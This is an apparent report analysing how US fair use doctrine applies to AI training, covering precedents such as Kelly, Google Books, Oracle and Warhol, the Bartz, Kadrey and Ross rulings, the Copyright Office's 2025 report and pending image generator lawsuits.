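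Leval wrote that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use" and that the authors' claim would have been strong if Google had let the public read the digitised books. The court also considered whether hackers might steal the scans, and found no unreasonable risk on the evidence. Google's win shows that a company can keep its copies, but it may then have to prove that they are secure. Deleting images could help a developer on this point, because erased images cannot leak.

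### What the Supreme Court has added since

In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc*, decided in 2021, a majority of the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of code from Java SE, a software platform, was fair use. Google had copied roughly 11,500 lines into its Android phone system so that programmers could keep using commands they already knew, and those lines stayed in the finished product. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Google v. Oracle* reports that the vote was 6–2, and that the Court assumed without deciding that copyright protected the code.

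The decision helps AI developers in two ways. The Court treated using existing code on a new kind of device as transformative, much as the Ninth Circuit had in *Connectix*. It also considered harm to the public and, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, was concerned that Oracle would have too much power over the development of new applications. But Google had copied only the lines that programmers needed, and the Court attributed Oracle's losses to programmers' habits rather than to anything expressive in the code. This reasoning is harder to apply to photographs, because their value usually lies in how they look.

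Two years later the Court took a narrower view of transformative use in a case about Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. *Vanity Fair* had licensed the photograph for one use, as the basis for an illustration by Andy Warhol, but Warhol made a series of portraits from it. After Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to the publisher Condé Nast for a commemorative magazine, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol's portrait was transformative because it gave the photograph a new meaning.

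In the Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), seven of the nine justices held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. They accepted that Warhol had added new expression, but both pictures were portraits of Prince for use in magazine stories about him, and the foundation had licensed its version for money. Willamette Law Online's *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts v. Goldsmith* (2023) summarises the rule that the first factor will probably weigh against fair use if the two uses have the same or highly similar purposes and the new one is commercial, unless the copier has some other justification. Dorsey (2023) explains that the Court contrasted this with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans, which commented on consumerism by using a logo designed to sell soup.

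After *Warhol*, a new meaning or aesthetic is no longer enough to make a use transformative, as some lower courts had held. The search engine cases are less vulnerable to this change, because the judges in *Kelly* and *Google Books* had already asked whether the copy served a different function. The *Warhol* majority cited *Google Books* in explaining why a different purpose can justify copying. *Connectix* looks weaker, since the Virtual Game Station did much the same job as a PlayStation. However, *Oracle* still supports that kind of result for functional software.

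Under *Warhol*, it also matters which use a court is judging. The Court considered only the 2016 licence and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portraits, as TheTMCA points out. An AI developer will want a court to look at the training copies, which exist for computation, while a photographer will want it to look at the product. If a magazine can use an image generator to illustrate an article, the generator can serve the same purpose as a stock photograph. *Sega* favours the developer, because the court gave more weight to Accolade's direct purpose of studying the code than to its ultimate purpose of selling games. In *Kelly* and *Google Books*, however, the judges paid close attention to what the public received.

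### Whether these cases reach AI training

Both sides have cited these precedents to a New York court that is hearing claims by newspapers and authors against OpenAI. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article by a technology industry association about its brief in the case, argues that developers copy works to extract statistical patterns, not to show the works' expression to anyone. CCIA calls this "intermediate, non-expressive copying". The patterns can include facts that no photographer owns, such as that harbours tend to look orange at dusk. On CCIA's view, a developer is doing what Accolade did, on a much larger scale.

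The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in an October 2026 brief that training has no transformative purpose. It says that *Warhol* significantly undermines the older decisions, and that the search engine, reverse-engineering and *Oracle* cases are distinguishable anyway. It also urges the court not to follow *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, two 2025 rulings that found that training language models was fair use.

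The argument from unprotected information is strongest where the software extracts only a description, such as a caption score. It is weaker for generators because, besides learning general patterns that nobody owns, they can memorise individual pictures, as CompVis acknowledged for Stable Diffusion. The necessity argument in *Sega* is also harder to apply to photographs, because people can see what a photograph shows without copying it. Developers can answer that nobody can find patterns across a billion photographs by eye, and that a computer has to copy pictures to process them. That explains why they must copy some photographs, but not why they need a particular photographer's work without a licence. Accolade, by contrast, could learn what a Genesis required only from Sega's code.

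A developer might argue instead that copyright barely protects the copied material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) and several library groups argued this for Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's summaries of court rulings to build a legal search tool. They said the summaries mostly restated what judges had written. Few photographers would face this objection, since the Ninth Circuit treated both Kelly's and Perfect 10's pictures as creative works.

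Rightsholders' other main answer is that generators can replace the originals, whereas search engines sent people to them. The court in *Kelly* found no market harm largely because anyone who wanted a usable picture still had to visit Kelly's site. Someone who generates a picture of a desert canyon does not need to visit the site. Developers can reply, again citing *Sega*, that copyright does not protect anyone from competition by new works that copy none of their expression. But Accolade sold only a handful of games, most of which it had originally developed for other machines. None of these courts had to consider a product that can make competing pictures on demand, in any quantity.

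The table compares Arriba's search engine with the two image pipelines described earlier.

| | Arriba's search engine | LAION's caption filtering | Training an image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software makes from a photograph | A thumbnail | A similarity score and other data | Small changes to the model's weights |
| What happens to the downloaded picture | Arriba deleted it | LAION did not save it at this stage | Developers often keep it for further passes |
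| What the public receives | The thumbnail, with a link | The link, caption and scores | New pictures |
| Whether users can find the photographer's site | Yes | Yes, while the link works | Usually not |

LAION's filtering closely resembles what the Ninth Circuit allowed in *Kelly*, and LAION showed the public even less of each photograph than Arriba did. A photographer could still point out that Arriba's links sent Kelly visitors who might buy a book or a travel package, whereas LAION's links mostly bring programs that download the picture for training. An image generator is further from *Kelly* because it usually gives users no link, and the picture it produces may be all they wanted.

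## US law: the rulings on AI training

Three American rulings have applied these precedents to AI training, all involving text. In June 2025, two federal trial judges in northern California held, two days apart, that training a large language model on authors' books was fair use. They disagreed about pirated source files and about what counts as market harm. In September 2026, a federal appeals court held that training a legal search tool on a competitor's notes was not fair use.

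The rulings in all three cases came at summary judgment, when a judge can rule without a trial if there is no real dispute about the important facts. The outcomes therefore depended heavily on the evidence each side had submitted.

### Bartz v. Anthropic: each use judged separately

Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The company had built a central library of books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from three pirate collections: Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it started buying print books, eventually millions of them. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic planned to "store everything forever", and it kept books even after deciding not to train on them.

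In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Anthropic argued that its copying served a single use, training, which justified every copy made along the way. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. Following *Warhol*, he looked at what Anthropic had done with the copies rather than what it had hoped to do with them, and found that building a general-purpose library was a separate use. He could therefore reach different fair use conclusions for different copies.

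| Copy | How it came about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated library file | Anthropic downloaded it and kept it | Not fair use |
| Scanned library file | Anthropic bought the book, scanned it and discarded the paper | Fair use, as a change of format |
| Working copy | Engineers copied a library file into a training set | Fair use |
| Cleaned copy | Anthropic removed headers, footers and page numbers | Fair use |
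| Tokenised copy | Anthropic turned the text into sequences of numbers and copied them repeatedly during training | Fair use |
| Copy inside the model | Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that the trained model held compressed versions of their books | Fair use |
| Other copies from the library | Engineers made them for purposes other than training | Undecided, for lack of evidence |

Anthropic's working, cleaned and tokenised copies have close counterparts in image training: the saved file, the resized picture, and the pixels or latents. Anthropic admitted it could not practically estimate how many of its copies it had made. Alsup excused them as a group and did not ask how long each one lasted. The plaintiffs had conceded that they were not suing over derivative works, but Alsup did not decide what that meant for the tokenised copies, because Anthropic did not rely on the concession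 and had used those copies transformatively.

On the first factor, Alsup called training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to the education of a writer who reads and remembers the classics. He held this view even assuming that the model had memorised the books, because Anthropic's filters kept the text from users and the authors did not claim that any infringing output had reached the public. He wrote that they would have a different case if it had. He also accepted that Anthropic had chosen the authors' books for the quality of their writing. His ruling therefore does not depend on CCIA's argument that training extracts only patterns that nobody owns.

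The second factor favoured the authors for every copy. The third favoured Anthropic for the training copies, although it had copied whole books, because none of the text reached the public. The authors objected that Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on none. Alsup thought this a stronger point, but answered that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary. He reasoned that a model needs billions of words, and that if using so many books is reasonable, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using the next. A developer could give the same answer to photographers who asked why it needed their particular pictures. The weakness of this answer is that the more works a developer takes, the less each owner's objection counts.

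On the fourth factor, the authors argued that language models would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. The authors also claimed they had lost fees for licensing their books for training. Alsup assumed that a market for such licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it.

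Alsup excused the scanned library files on the narrower ground that Anthropic had paid for the books, each digital copy replaced a paper one, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shared any of the copies outside the company. All four fair-use factors weighed against the pirated files. Each pirated copy replaced a purchase, and Anthropic kept the files whether or not it trained on them. Anthropic relied on *Sega*, but Alsup pointed out that Accolade had started with game cartridges it had bought. In his view, neither *Sega* nor *Connectix* allows a copier to treat its first copy as an intermediate one.

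Alsup contrasted Anthropic's library with Arriba's immediate deletion of full-size photographs, giving that deletion more weight than the *Kelly* court had. Prompt deletion helps show that a copy had only one purpose, and a developer that keeps its files for unspecified research loses that evidence. But Alsup doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was on sale. He called such copying "irredeemably infringing" even if the copier uses the file at once and then discards it. He added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, so the remark is not part of his holding.

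Piracy may matter less for pictures on the open web. Alsup distinguished Anthropic from Google in *Perfect 10*, which had copied pirated photographs only incidentally while indexing the sites that displayed them. Downloading whatever pictures a crawler finds is closer to Google's indexing than to Anthropic's downloading from collections it knew were pirated. But a developer that took stock photographs from a pirate archive would be in much the same position as Anthropic.

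Alsup also held gaps in the evidence against Anthropic, which had the burden of proof. Anthropic had produced a spreadsheet showing which books went into which training sets, and then taken it back. Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, but the parties settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

### Kadrey v. Meta: fair use on a thin record

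Meta, the owner of Facebook, also wanted books to train its Llama models. It discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but only one publisher named a price, and publishers generally did not hold the rights Meta needed. Meta then turned to "shadow libraries", sites that offer books for free whether or not they are in copyright. It downloaded LibGen in October 2022 and a larger compilation, Anna's Archive, in early 2024. Thirteen authors sued Meta, which had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books.

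Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court as Alsup, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). He thought the use was plainly transformative because people read the authors' books for entertainment or education but use Llama to edit emails, translate text and write code. Even with prompts designed to extract training text, neither side's expert got Llama to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. He also found for Meta on the third factor, because a whole book is more useful for training a model than half of one.

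Chhabria and Alsup treated the source files differently. Chhabria agreed that downloading a book and training on it are separate uses, but he judged the download by its ultimate purpose and found it transformative because the training was. He wrote that calling the downloads piracy begs the question, because a court considers fair use to decide whether the copying was lawful. Meta's use of shadow libraries could still have mattered if its downloads had helped them survive, for example through advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of this.

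The plaintiffs also complained that Meta had made more copies than it needed. It had first downloaded LibGen only to see whether books were useful for training. Chhabria called this a reasonable first step and cited *Connectix* for the point that fair use does not require the fewest possible copies. His approach would help a developer that rejects most of what it downloads, as LAION did when it filtered pictures by caption. On Alsup's approach, a court would ask what LAION did with the rejected pictures. At that stage LAION scored them and did not save them, which would be much easier to defend than what Anthropic did with its unused books.

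The second factor favoured the authors, and Chhabria rejected Meta's argument from intermediate copying. Meta said it had copied the books only to learn statistical relationships between words, much as Accolade had copied games to find their functional code. Chhabria answered that writers express themselves by choosing and ordering words, so statistics about word order are a product of that expression. He distinguished *Google Books* because Google's index would have worked equally well on books full of gibberish, while a language model needs good writing. A photographer could make the same point about an image generator, which needs well-composed pictures to learn to produce them.

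### Market dilution

Chhabria considered the fourth factor the most important. He examined three possible harms to the authors' market from training and rejected two. The first was that Llama might reproduce their books, but it repeated too little of them to matter. The second was the loss of licence fees for training. He found that argument circular because every unlicensed use costs the owner the fee for that use, so an owner who could count the fee would always win the fourth factor.

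He found *market dilution* far more promising. On this theory, a model harms the market for the works it learned from by helping people make huge numbers of competing works, even if none of those works copies anything. For example, a reader who buys a generated romance novel may not buy one by a human author. Chhabria expected dilution to have little effect on the sales of an established author such as Agatha Christie, but he thought it might stop a new author from being noticed or earning a living. He named images as a market that a good enough generator might greatly affect.

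His criticisms of the authors' evidence amount to a list of what a claimant should be able to show:

1. The defendant's own model can produce works of the relevant kind, or soon will.
2. Those works compete with the claimant's.
3. The competition reduces the claimant's sales by a significant amount.
4. The harm is greater than it would have been if the developer had not trained on copyright works.

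For the fourth item, Chhabria compared the present market with one in which the same kind of model exists but was trained only on other material. Photographers would have to show that training on copyright pictures made the generator a stronger competitor. A developer could reply that a model trained on licensed or public-domain pictures would have harmed their market as much, but that would weaken the developer's claim under the third factor that it needed the copyright pictures. Chhabria noticed the same tension in Meta's case. Meta justified copying whole books by saying that they made Llama better, which also suggests that they made Llama better at competing with their authors.

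Meta and a group of law professors objected that only harm from infringing outputs counts against fair use. Copyright does not cover a genre or a subject, so on this view a romance novelist cannot object to another romance novel, however it was written. They also relied on *Sega*, where the Ninth Circuit had accepted competition from Accolade's games as legitimate. Chhabria replied that lost sales harm an author whether or not the competing work infringes. He added that Accolade's games had not benefited from the creative parts of Sega's code, whereas Llama produces better text because it was trained on the authors' expression.

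Alsup and Chhabria disagree about whether the protected expression must appear in the competing product for dilution to count as market harm. If it must, dilution is ordinary competition and Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren is sound. If copying expression to build the product is enough, the comparison fails. Chhabria thought it also failed on scale, because one person with a model can produce countless works. His view fits the statute's wording, which refers to the effect of "the use" on the market, and the use is the copying. But he acknowledged that dilution had never decided a case before, and judges who follow him will have to separate sales lost to the copying from sales lost to the technology in general.

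The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they had barely argued market dilution. Their complaint did not mention it, and their expert only briefly discussed reports of AI-written books on Amazon. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales shortly after Meta released Llama 3. Chhabria said he had no choice but to rule for Meta, and that the ruling affected only these thirteen plaintiffs. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to other users while downloading them.

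He also wrote that training generative models on copyrighted works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) classes that statement as dicta, or remarks that were not necessary to the decision. Other judges may find it persuasive, but it is a prediction about evidence that nobody had yet presented to him.

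### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: training a direct competitor

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court ruling, and link each one to the relevant passage. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from about ten million uncopyrighted rulings.

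Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 training memos. Each one set out a legal question and four to six passages, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based their questions on thousands of headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross used the memos to train its software to recognise which passages answer a question well. The tool quoted existing rulings and did not generate new text.

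In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (2025), Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, ruled for Thomson Reuters. He had left fair use to a jury in 2023 but changed his mind. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the underlying rulings, and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied.

Ross argued that this was intermediate copying, because its users never saw a headnote. By the time the software ran, the headnotes had become "numerical data", in words quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Bibas rejected the comparison with *Sega* and *Connectix*. Those cases concerned computer code, which serves a functional purpose, and the copying in them was necessary to innovate, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains. Bibas found that Ross's copying was not necessary.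 The appeal record supports him, since it describes headnotes as "an easy way" of framing questions, which suggests that the memo writers could have framed their own.

Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticises the reasoning. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar whose work Meta's side also cited against market dilution, finds it puzzling that Bibas denied the use was transformative while accepting that Ross's tool gave users public court rulings rather than headnotes. He also objects that Bibas ignored *Google Books* and similar cases, which excused copying whole texts and had nothing to do with software. This objection answers the point about code well, but it is weaker on competition because Google's search tool did not replace the books.

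The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026, in the first appellate ruling on fair use in AI training. Writing for the three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and that Ross's use was unfair because it aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, reported that the judges had pressed Ross on both substitution and transformative use at the June hearing.

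An appeals court can affirm an order without adopting every reason the trial judge gave. Bibas had found harm to the markets for legal research and for AI training data. In its summary, the panel mentioned only direct competition. *Ross* is therefore safer to cite against a product that substitutes for the original than in support of a right to training fees.

*Ross* offers little guidance on temporary copies, because Ross relied on the fact that users never saw the headnotes, not on how soon it deleted them. The case does show that hiding the copies from users is not enough if the product serves the same purpose as the original, and that the maker of a non-generative tool can lose. A rival that trained its own picture search on a picture agency's keywords would have the same problem as Ross, even if it erased every file afterwards.

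Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. The Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Thomson Reuters had argued for a narrow decision. Its appeal brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, accepted that copying for AI might be fair use in other circumstances. The Copyright Alliance takes a broader view. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) treats the decision as a warning to generative AI companies.

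Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court on both fair use and *merger*, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. If merger applies to the headnotes, Ross did not need a fair use defence. Merger would rarely help a developer against a photographer, since there are many ways to photograph almost anything.

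### What can be reconciled, and what cannot

The table compares the rulings. Entries marked "trial court" describe Bibas's decision and not necessarily the Third Circuit's reasoning.

| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Chatbot | General-purpose language model | Search tool competing with Westlaw |
| Purpose of the training | Highly transformative | Highly transformative | Highly similar to the original's |
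| Nature of the work | Favours the authors | Favours the authors | Favours Ross (trial court) |
| Amount used in training | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta | Favours Ross (trial court) |
| Competing works or products | Do not count unless they infringe | Can count, but the authors lacked evidence | Count, as a direct substitute |
| Lost fees for training | Do not count | Do not count | Count (trial court) |

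Much of the difference in outcome follows from the products. Alsup distinguished Bibas's decision on the ground that Ross had used material from one tool for finding court rulings to train another, and that Ross's tool was not generative. Chhabria left room for a similar distinction, writing in a footnote that training might be less transformative if a company designed its model to make works that compete with the originals. All three courts could therefore agree that a developer's position is weaker the more closely its product does the same job as the works it copied.

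This explanation does not remove the conflict over dilution. Alsup and Chhabria considered the same kind of product under the same Ninth Circuit precedents, and gave opposite answers on whether a flood of non-infringing works can count as harm. An author with good evidence of lost sales from such works would have a strong case before Chhabria, but Alsup would regard it as irrelevant.

The rulings also conflict over source files. Suppose a developer downloads a pirated archive of photographs, trains a model on it and deletes the archive the next day. Chhabria would find the download fair if the training was fair. Alsup would probably find it infringing despite the deletion. Chhabria said he was departing from Alsup on this point, and Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the treatment of piracy among the main differences between the rulings. A developer that uses only lawful sources and deletes its files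 after training largely avoids the problem.

The two California judges declined to count lost licence fees as harm to the owner, whereas Bibas counted them. Their objection, that counting the fees is circular, is convincing if the use is otherwise fair, because an owner has no right to charge for a fair use. It is less convincing if the new product is a substitute, since the owner then has a reason to refuse a licence or charge a high price for it. That may explain why counting lost fees seemed more natural in *Ross*, where Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search on the headnotes.

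None of these decisions settles the law for the whole country. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same court. The Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands, so judges in California or New York may follow its opinion but do not have to.

### Cases still pending

Ross is seeking a rehearing before the full Third Circuit to overturn the decision. In October 2026 it asked for time until 3 November to file its petition, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It has since filed, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. Federal appeals courts grant few such petitions, and this one appears to be still pending.

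The next ruling on a generative model may come in *Concord v. Anthropic*, also in the northern California court. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs. In March 2026 they asked Judge Lee to rule that neither training Claude on the lyrics nor Claude's output of them was fair use (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). In April Anthropic asked for a ruling that the training was fair use, and argued that users, not the company, cause any output of lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

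Outputs are directly at issue in this case, whereas the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not challenge them. Lyrics are also closer to photographs than books are, in that a single response can reproduce the whole work.

Lee's comments in October gave no clear sign of how she would rule. At one hearing she appeared open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. In early November a California judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Those claims appear to belong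 to a second, larger suit, separate from the one awaiting a fair use decision.

The New York cases against OpenAI also appear to be awaiting a ruling on fair use. That court must follow Second Circuit precedent, which includes both *Google Books* and *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). In *Texaco*, a company had photocopied journal articles that publishers were already licensing for copying, and the court counted the lost licence fees as market harm. Newspapers that already sell training licences could cite *Texaco* to argue that their lost fees should count too, although Alsup and Chhabria declined to count such fees. Newspapers may also have better evidence of dilution than novelists, since Chhabria named news as another market that generated text might badly damage.

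## US law: how fair use may apply to image generators

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether training an image generator is fair use. The likely answer has to be inferred from rulings about training on text, older cases about photographs and search engines, and a 2025 report by the U.S. Copyright Office.

### What changes when the works are pictures

The second fair use factor, the nature of the work, will usually favour the photographer or illustrator because most pictures are creative. That alone rarely changes the outcome, and the writers who sued in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* won this factor but still lost on training. The creativity of the pictures also bears on the developer's purpose. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that a developer could train on images that street-mapping cars or security cameras collect automatically, yet developers often choose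 attractive pictures such as stock photographs. In the Office's view, this suggests they want output with the same expressive qualities as the originals. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, trained later versions on pictures that a scoring model had rated as attractive. A developer could reply that street cameras never record most of what users ask for, such as weddings or watercolours, but this explains only why it needs varied pictures, not why it selects attractive ones.

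The third factor is the amount used. Developers copy each picture whole, as Arriba did in *Kelly*. The Office considers this harder to justify for a generator than for image search, because a search engine needs a whole picture to give information about it, whereas a generator doesn't need any particular picture. But the Office accepts that today's general-purpose models probably need huge numbers of complete works. Getty Images, a large picture agency, told the Office that for visual training the quality of the pictures may matter more than the quantity. If so, developers have a weaker case for copying billions of them.

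The amount that reaches the public also matters. Google Books showed only snippets, but a generator that reproduces a training picture shows the whole work. The Office cites a model that responded to the name "Ann Graham Lotz" with a near-copy of a portrait from its training data. Developers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training, blocking some prompts and checking outputs. The Office would count the third factor less heavily against a developer whose safeguards work.

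It is also harder to argue that an image generator serves a new purpose. In *Kadrey*, Meta could point to uses of Llama unrelated to reading books, but people mostly use an image generator to get pictures. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), which the Office cites, the Ninth Circuit held that a searchable database of full-size property photographs was not transformative, because the photographs still served "to artfully depict rooms and properties". *VHT* is not a direct precedent, because a generator usually makes new pictures rather than displaying the originals. But someone who generates a picture of a kitchen for a design website is using it much as Zillow used VHT's photographs.

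### Licences for training images

Picture agencies already license images for AI training. OpenAI began licensing pictures from Shutterstock in 2021, and in July 2023 the two companies signed a new six-year agreement. Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, according to press coverage cited by the U.S. Copyright Office, and its customers have included Meta and LG. In September 2023 Getty launched a generator built with the chipmaker Nvidia and trained on Getty's own library. A year later the film studio Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, an AI video company, train a model on its films for the studio's own use.

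Few companies publish a price per image. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Freepik, a Spanish stock-image company, had licensed most of its 200 million images to two large technology companies for 2 to 4 cents each. At that price, licensing the 2.3 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B would have cost $46 million to $92 million, not counting the cost of finding and paying millions of separate owners.

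The Office would count lost licence fees as market harm if the licensing market is "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", a test it takes from *Texaco*. If licences can meet a developer's needs, the fourth factor will count against unlicensed training. If the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, there is no market to harm and the factor may favour the developer. The result could differ between pictures in the same training run, because a stock agency can license millions of photographs in one contract, but a developer could hardly negotiate with everyone who has posted a holiday photo.

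Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees. Dunning and Bepko (2026) note in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* that Chhabria also called the market for licensing books "theoretical". That description doesn't fit stock photographs, though his objection that counting such fees is circular would still apply. In the New York litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance opposes the judges' view, arguing that robust licensing markets exist and that harm to them should count.

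The existing deals are weaker evidence than they seem. The Office acknowledges that some developers may have bought licences to avoid legal uncertainty, while others may not have bought them because they relied on fair use. Shutterstock's chief executive said that many customers wanted good descriptions of the pictures as well as legally obtained files. Part of the $104 million therefore probably paid for captions and convenient delivery, which a developer might buy even if training needed no licence.

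### The Copyright Office's report

The Office released its report on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version" and said it expected no substantive changes in the final one. Less than 24 hours later, the government dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*. No final version had appeared by July 2025, when the law firm blog HHR Art Law published *sneak peak copyright office releases pre publication version of third report* (2025). Dunning and Bepko still cited the pre-publication text in April 2026 and described it as "not controlling".

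The U.S. Copyright Office considers noncommercial research or analysis likely to be fair if the model's outputs cannot reproduce parts of the works. It considers copying expressive works from pirate sources unlikely to be fair if the aim is to generate unrestricted competing content and licences are reasonably available. Many uses fall between these two. The Office thinks that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but that training a model on one type of work to produce more of it for the same audience is "at best, modestly transformative". Further training a model on an animated series so that it can draw the characters would hardly be transformative.

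A commercial image generator trained on pictures from the open web probably falls in the middle of this scale. Its training data is varied and did not come from a pirate archive, but its output can compete with the originals, some of which can be licensed. A generator built and marketed to replace stock photography would be closer to the unfair end.

In deciding whether research copying is commercial, the US Copyright Office looks at what the copying is for, not whether the organisation is a charity or a company. A company can train an experimental model and publish a paper about it without the use being commercial, while a non-profit that sells access to its dataset is making a commercial use. Rightsholders complain of "data laundering", in which a company funds a research body to build a dataset or model and then uses it in a product. The Office considers the financial links between the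 parties relevant. In Stable Diffusion's case, the non-profit LAION assembled the dataset, the university group CompVis released the first model, and Stability AI donated the computing time and built a business on the model. A court could treat LAION's copying as research and still find that Stability AI's was commercial.

The Copyright Office doesn't count deletion of the copies in a developer's favour. It says fairness will depend on which works the developer used, from what source, for what purpose and with what controls on the outputs, but it doesn't list how long the developer keeps the copies. Retention could still matter indirectly as evidence of purpose, as it did in *Bartz*. The Office notes that major developers often keep their datasets for future projects.

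The Office accepts that market dilution can count as harm, a view Chhabria adopted a month later in *Kadrey*. It adds that imitating an artist's style can count too, and cites the many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli that users generated in March 2025. Copyright does not protect style, so a new drawing in an illustrator's style may not infringe. The Office argues that the developer still copied the illustrator's drawings, and that this copying made the imitation possible. Developers can object that this would give artists indirect control over style, which the law leaves free for everyone. The Office calls the issue "uncharted territory".

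A more recent appeals ruling, *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), gives developers some support. The case was about a website that had republished a photograph, and Judge Leval, writing for the Second Circuit, discussed the harm caused when a copy gives the public the original's protected expression. Dunning and Bepko, whose firm has defended AI developers, expect the opinion to guide the New York court in the OpenAI litigation. The opinion fits Alsup's narrow view of market harm better than the Office's broad one, but it did not concern AI or dilution.

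The Office also rejected two general defences of training. The first is that training makes no use of a work's expression, which the Office found inconsistent with developers' preference for attractive pictures. The second is that a model learns as a person does, the comparison Alsup later relied on. The Office replied that a student may not copy a whole library to learn from it, and that a model can produce works at a speed and scale no person can match.

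### The image cases

Artists, picture agencies and film studios are suing the makers of image generators in California. Several of their claims have survived a motion to dismiss, but this does not settle whether fair use applies. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Courts usually decide fair use later, based on the evidence, at summary judgment or trial.

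*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the oldest of these cases. Sarah Andersen, a cartoonist, and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art website DeviantArt. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let their copyright claims proceed, including a claim that Stability AI had induced others to infringe by distributing Stable Diffusion. He dismissed claims that the companies had unlawfully removed copyright information from the pictures. DeviantArt argued that it only used a finished model and took no part in training it, but it stayed in the case because of the artists' theory that the model itself contains their works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that Orrick has since moved the summary judgment hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027.

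Getty's case against Stability AI is at an earlier stage. Getty alleges that the company copied more than 12 million photographs to train its models. On 23 April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson refused to dismiss most of the case, including the copyright claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Getty's separate British case did not settle whether the training copies were lawful.

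Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that Evox Productions, which specialises in photographs of cars, sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt in 2026 over at least 100,000 pictures. Evox's photographs may be less creative than Andersen's drawings, which would help the defendants slightly on the second factor. But if a car website can generate a usable picture of a particular car model, Evox may be able to identify lost sales more easily than an illustrator could.

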